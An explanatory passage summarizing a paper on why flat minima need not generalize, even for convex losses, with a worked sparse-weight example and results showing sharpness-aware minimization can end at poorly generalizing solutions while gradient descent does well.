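In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) list Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) among several groups that warn against treating flatness as a universal predictor of generalization. The paper, first posted in 2025, proves that the link between flatness and generalization can fail even for convex losses, which have no bad local minima. Its definition of flatness is very strict, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some distance of the minimum. Even under this definition, there are problems in which a flat minimum does badly on new data, however many training examples there are, while a sharp minimum does as well as possible.

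A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each training example switches on a random half of the weights. An example's loss is zero if its switched-on weights form a vector no longer than 1, and otherwise it is the square of the excess length. With 20 training examples and 10 million weights, about ten weights are never switched on. If one of these is set to 2 and all the other weights are zero, the training loss is zero at every point within a distance of 1, so the minimum is perfectly flat. But half of all new examples switch that weight on, and each has a loss of 1.

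When a weight that some training example switches on equals 1 and the others are zero, increasing that weight raises the training loss. This minimum is therefore not flat by the same definition, yet its loss is zero on every possible example. The surface is flat along the weights that no training example switches on only because the training data contain no information about them.

Methods that deliberately search for flatness can have the same problem. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, to try to steer training away from sharp minima. Schliserman and colleagues prove that, in a convex setting, SAM can converge to a sharp minimum and can also end at a solution that does badly on new data. A closely related method that uses the worst nearby point does reach a flat minimum, but that minimum can also do badly on new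 data. In the same setting, ordinary gradient descent and SGD with a suitable learning rate provably do well on new data without searching for flatness.
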